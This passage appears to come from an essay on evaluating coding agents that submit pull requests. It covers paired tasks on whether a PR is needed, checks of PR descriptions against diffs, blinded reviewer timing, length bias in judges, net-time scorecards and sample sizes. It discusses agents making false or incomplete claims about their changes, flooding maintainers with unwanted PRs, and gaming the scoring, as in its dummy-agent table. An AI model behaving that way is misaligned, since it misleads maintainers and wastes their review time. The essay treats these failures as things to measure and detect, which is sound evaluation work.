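The agent should work in a private copy of a real project as it stood on a certain date, including its issues, open and closed pull requests, comments and contribution rules. Without this history, the agent can't find out that a change is unnecessary.

The most informative tasks come in pairs. In one version, an issue in tally's tracker reports the missing last row and nobody has worked on it. The other version is identical except that another contributor's fix is waiting for review. A good agent opens a pull request in the first case and reports the existing one in the second. An agent that always submits a pull request, or never does, fails at least one version of every pair.

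Other pairs can change a different fact:

| Open a pull request | Open nothing |
|---|---|
| The bug occurs on the current version | A merged change has already fixed it, but the issue is still open |
| A user can trigger the crash | Every function that calls the code prevents it |
| A maintainer has agreed to the feature | The maintainers are still discussing it |
| The project accepts agents' work | Its rules forbid it |

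The agent should get the same short instruction in both versions, such as "Fix issue 212", and the same way to report back without submitting anything. If only the second version mentioned that doing nothing was allowed, the agent could infer the right answer from the instruction.

Stopping counts as correct only if the agent's report gives the right reason. An agent that stopped because it couldn't install the project would otherwise get credit for noticing the duplicate. Task writers should also confirm with the project's maintainers that they wouldn't have wanted a pull request, since the public record may not show this.

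### Checking the claims

The evaluators list the factual statements in each pull request's title and description and compare them with the diff, as described earlier. They run the code to check claims about speed, tests or bug fixes. They can also check a statement such as "all tests pass" against the commands in the full record of the agent's session.

A language model can prepare the list and mark doubtful statements. People should check everything it marks and a random sample of what it accepts, because model judges have approved many unsupported claims.

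Evaluators should count the false claims in each pull request, not their share of all claims. Suppose a description makes three claims and one is false, so the share is 33%. If the agent adds nine trivial true claims, the share falls to 8%, but the false claim still misleads the reviewer, who also has more to read.

An agent can avoid false claims by writing almost nothing, so evaluators also need to count important changes that the description leaves out. The task's author can list these for the reference solution. But an agent may solve the problem another way, so someone still has to look through its diff for new dependencies, changed defaults and other unexpected changes. Evaluators need to separately check the stated reason for the change against the issue or the operator's request.

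### Timing reviewers who don't know the author

The reviewers should be people who know the project well enough to merge changes to it. The evaluation counts the time they spend reading the description, looking at the code, trying it out and writing comments. If they ask for a correction, the agent gets a chance to respond, and the time reviewers spend on the second round counts too. Hours when nobody is working on the pull request don't count.

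METR's reviews are a useful model. Its reviewers worked on GitHub in a private copy of the project and recorded how long each review took. They also recorded how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, which gives an estimate of the time a good contribution saves. METR had no working CI for the old versions of the projects and told reviewers to ignore whether a patch included tests. A fuller evaluation should provide CI results and judge the tests, since agents now write so many.

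Reviewers who know that an agent wrote a change may review it more strictly, or trust it more if they like the agent. The evaluators should remove account names, footers and model credits, and mix in pull requests by people. They shouldn't rewrite the description to hide its style, because the description is part of what they are testing. Some reviewers will still recognise an agent, so the evaluators can ask every reviewer to guess the author after each review, then compare the results of those who guessed right with the rest.

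A short review time is good only if the review was careful. To check this, evaluators should plant a serious mistake in some pull requests. If reviewers approve an agent's pull requests in four minutes each but miss most of the planted mistakes, the agent's descriptions may be making them less careful.

Reviewing several answers to the same issue could also affect the results, because the reviewer already understands the problem after the first one. METR spread these answers over separate rounds and found no sign that the order changed the decisions (p = 0.67). The test didn't cover review time, which probably falls with practice. Showing each reviewer the agents' answers in random order keeps the order from favoring any one agent.

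### Keeping length from influencing the judges

Some people may take a long, neatly organised description as a sign of careful work. Others may reject it because they are tired of reading such text. Adjusting the scores for length doesn't solve this, since complicated changes need longer explanations.

A direct test keeps the code the same and changes only the description. For a random sample of pull requests, the evaluators prepare a version with half the words and the same facts, and a second person confirms that nothing important is missing. Different reviewers get the two versions. The results for 40 reviews of each version might look like this:

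| Version | Approved | Median review time | Planted mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 of 40 | 19 minutes | 6 of 10 |
| Half-length | 25 of 40 | 14 minutes | 7 of 10 |

Here, length hardly affects approval but adds five minutes to each review. If reviewers had approved 34 of the originals and 25 of the short versions, the evaluators would have reason to suspect that padding improves an agent's score.

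A model judge needs the same test, as well as the earlier check using added filler and a false statement. Narrow questions also help. Extra text can't easily improve the answer to "Does the description explain who needed this change?", but a judge asked "How good is this description?" may reward polish. When a judge compares two pull requests, the evaluators should run the comparison again with the order reversed and discard any preference that changes.

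### Several submissions to one project

A single pull request can't show whether an agent learns from corrections or gradually makes a project worse. Each agent should therefore also work through a series of perhaps 20 tasks in the same project, with its accepted changes left in place and the reviews of its earlier work available.

If a reviewer explains after the second task that the project doesn't want comments describing old code, the agent shouldn't add any in the third. The evaluators record which corrections apply to later work and how often the agent ignores them. At the end of the series, they run all the hidden tests again on the combined result. They also look for problems that no single review would reveal, such as five special cases where one general solution would do, or three pages that explain the same setting.

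Review time will probably fall over the series, which could be because the agent has improved or because the reviewers have stopped checking. To find out which, the evaluators can give some of the later pull requests to people who haven't reviewed the agent's work before, or plant a mistake near the end and see whether the reviewers catch it.

Part of the evaluation should also have agents submit several pull requests at once. This would show whether they notice their own unfinished work and whether they keep submitting more when the reviewers have no time left.

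### What happens after the merge

The most realistic follow-up uses projects whose maintainers agree to accept a limited number of an agent's pull requests. Three and six months later, the evaluators check whether anyone has reverted each change, fixed a bug in it or corrected its documentation. They record how long this took and do the same for changes by people.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agentic PRs and 2,275 human ones from popular Python projects, looking for commits that had introduced bugs. The agentic PRs were about as likely as the human ones to contain such commits, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

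This is encouraging for agents, but it covers only accepted changes, and reviewers may have removed bugs before the merge. It also counts only bugs that somebody noticed. The wavesurfer.js fix might never appear in such data, because zooming still works and is just as slow as before. Evaluators therefore need to test the original claim on the merged code instead of only waiting for complaints.

### A scorecard for two agents

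Suppose agents A and B both have 60% of their pull requests merged. Each merge saves the maintainers 40 minutes of writing the change themselves, but A's pull requests take longer to review.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| PRs opened | 100 | 40 |
| PRs merged | 60 | 24 |
| Merge rate | 60% | 60% |
| Review minutes per PR | 30 | 12 |
| Total review minutes | 3,000 | 480 |
| Minutes saved by merges | 2,400 | 960 |
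| Net minutes | −600 | +480 |

The last row comes from this formula:

net minutes = merged PRs × minutes saved per merge − all PRs × review minutes per PR

The two agents have the same merge rate, and A has more merged PRs. But A takes ten more hours of the maintainers' time than it saves, while B saves them eight hours overall. At a 60% merge rate, the average review has to take less than 24 minutes (0.6 × 40) for the maintainers to save time.

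The comparison depends on how much time each merge saves. At 50 minutes per merge, A would break even. Above 70 minutes, A would save more in total than B because it gets more work merged. The project would still need 50 hours of reviewers' time, and a team with only eight hours could review all of B's pull requests or 16 of A's.

Later repairs reduce the savings further. If two of B's 24 merged changes each need 90 minutes of repair, B's savings fall from 480 minutes to 300.

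Net minutes shouldn't be the only score. They leave out the benefit to users, which may justify a long review when a pull request fixes a serious security flaw. Rare disasters can also get lost in the total, since an agent could save hundreds of minutes and still delete someone's data once. The scorecard should list false claims, unwanted pull requests and serious faults separately.

### How many pull requests to test

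A rare failure may not appear in a small evaluation. The score that compares descriptions with diffs flagged 1.7% of agentic PRs. If an agent fails at that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n pull requests is:

1 − (1 − 0.017)^n

Setting this to 0.95 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.983, or about 175.

| PRs tested | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 175 | 95% |

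Agents A and B could therefore be equally unreliable, and the evaluators would still be much more likely to catch A because it opened more pull requests. An agent with no failures in 175 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%.

Comparing two agents' failure rates takes far more data. The evaluators would need about 1,350 pull requests from each agent to have an 80% chance of telling one that fails 1.7% of the time from one that fails 3.4%. They would need more if many of the pull requests came from the same few projects, since one unusual project could then cause several failures. For the same reason, running the same task repeatedly doesn't replace new tasks.

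Large differences in review time are much easier to detect. If individual review times typically varied by about 20 minutes around the average, roughly 20 reviews per agent would usually be enough to detect the 18-minute difference between A and B.

### Cost and gaming

Having two people review 175 pull requests for 20 minutes each takes about 117 hours per agent. Running the tests and automated claim checks on all 175 but sending only a random 50 to the timed reviewers cuts the review time to about 33 hours. The 50 have to be chosen at random, because picking the ones that look interesting would distort the average.

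Writing the tasks can take longer than reviewing the results. The 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took over 6,000 hours to write, about 40 hours each, although Cognition can reuse them for every new model. A team that only wants to choose an agent for its own project could start with 30 or 40 old issues from its tracker. That would be enough to find large differences in review time, but not to rule out rare failures.

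Developers will eventually train their agents to do well on any measure that people care about. Lu and colleagues have each task's author try to earn a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, and then write a correct but unusual one to see whether the grading rejects it. The same idea works for the whole evaluation. Before testing real agents, the evaluators can submit work from dummy ones:

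| Dummy agent | What it would do well on | What should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens a PR | Unwanted PRs, review time | Missed-work rate |
| Writes no descriptions | False claims | Unmentioned changes, review time |
| Splits each fix into five PRs | Review minutes per PR | Total review minutes per task |
| Copies the project's last merged fix | Style, length | Hidden tests |

If a dummy gets a good overall result, the evaluators need to change the scoring.

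Keeping the tasks private, as FrontierCode does, makes it harder to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are fair. Publishing a few tasks in full and replacing some of the private ones each year would be a reasonable compromise. If a task is based on an old public issue, a model may also have read the real fix during training. Using recent issues, or adding new bugs to the private copy, reduces this risk.

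### When reviewers disagree

METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. They rated around 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about final details. A yes-or-no verdict loses this information, so reviewers could choose between merging the change as it is, merging it after a small correction, asking for major work, and rejecting it.

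The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects the score. Suppose each reviewer has a 68% chance of accepting a good patch, independently of the others. The patch passes 46% of the time if two reviewers must both accept it, and 76% of the time if a majority of three must. The gap would probably be smaller in practice because real reviewers share many standards. Even so, an evaluation should use the same rule for every agent and for any human pull requests it includes.

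Reviewers will also disagree for different reasons. If one misses a planted bug, a second reviewer can correct the error. But when two maintainers disagree about whether the project should have a feature, neither is necessarily wrong. A third vote would break the tie, but the agent couldn't have known the result. Evaluators should use a trial run to find tasks that cause such disagreements, then either leave them out or count asking the maintainers first as the right answer.
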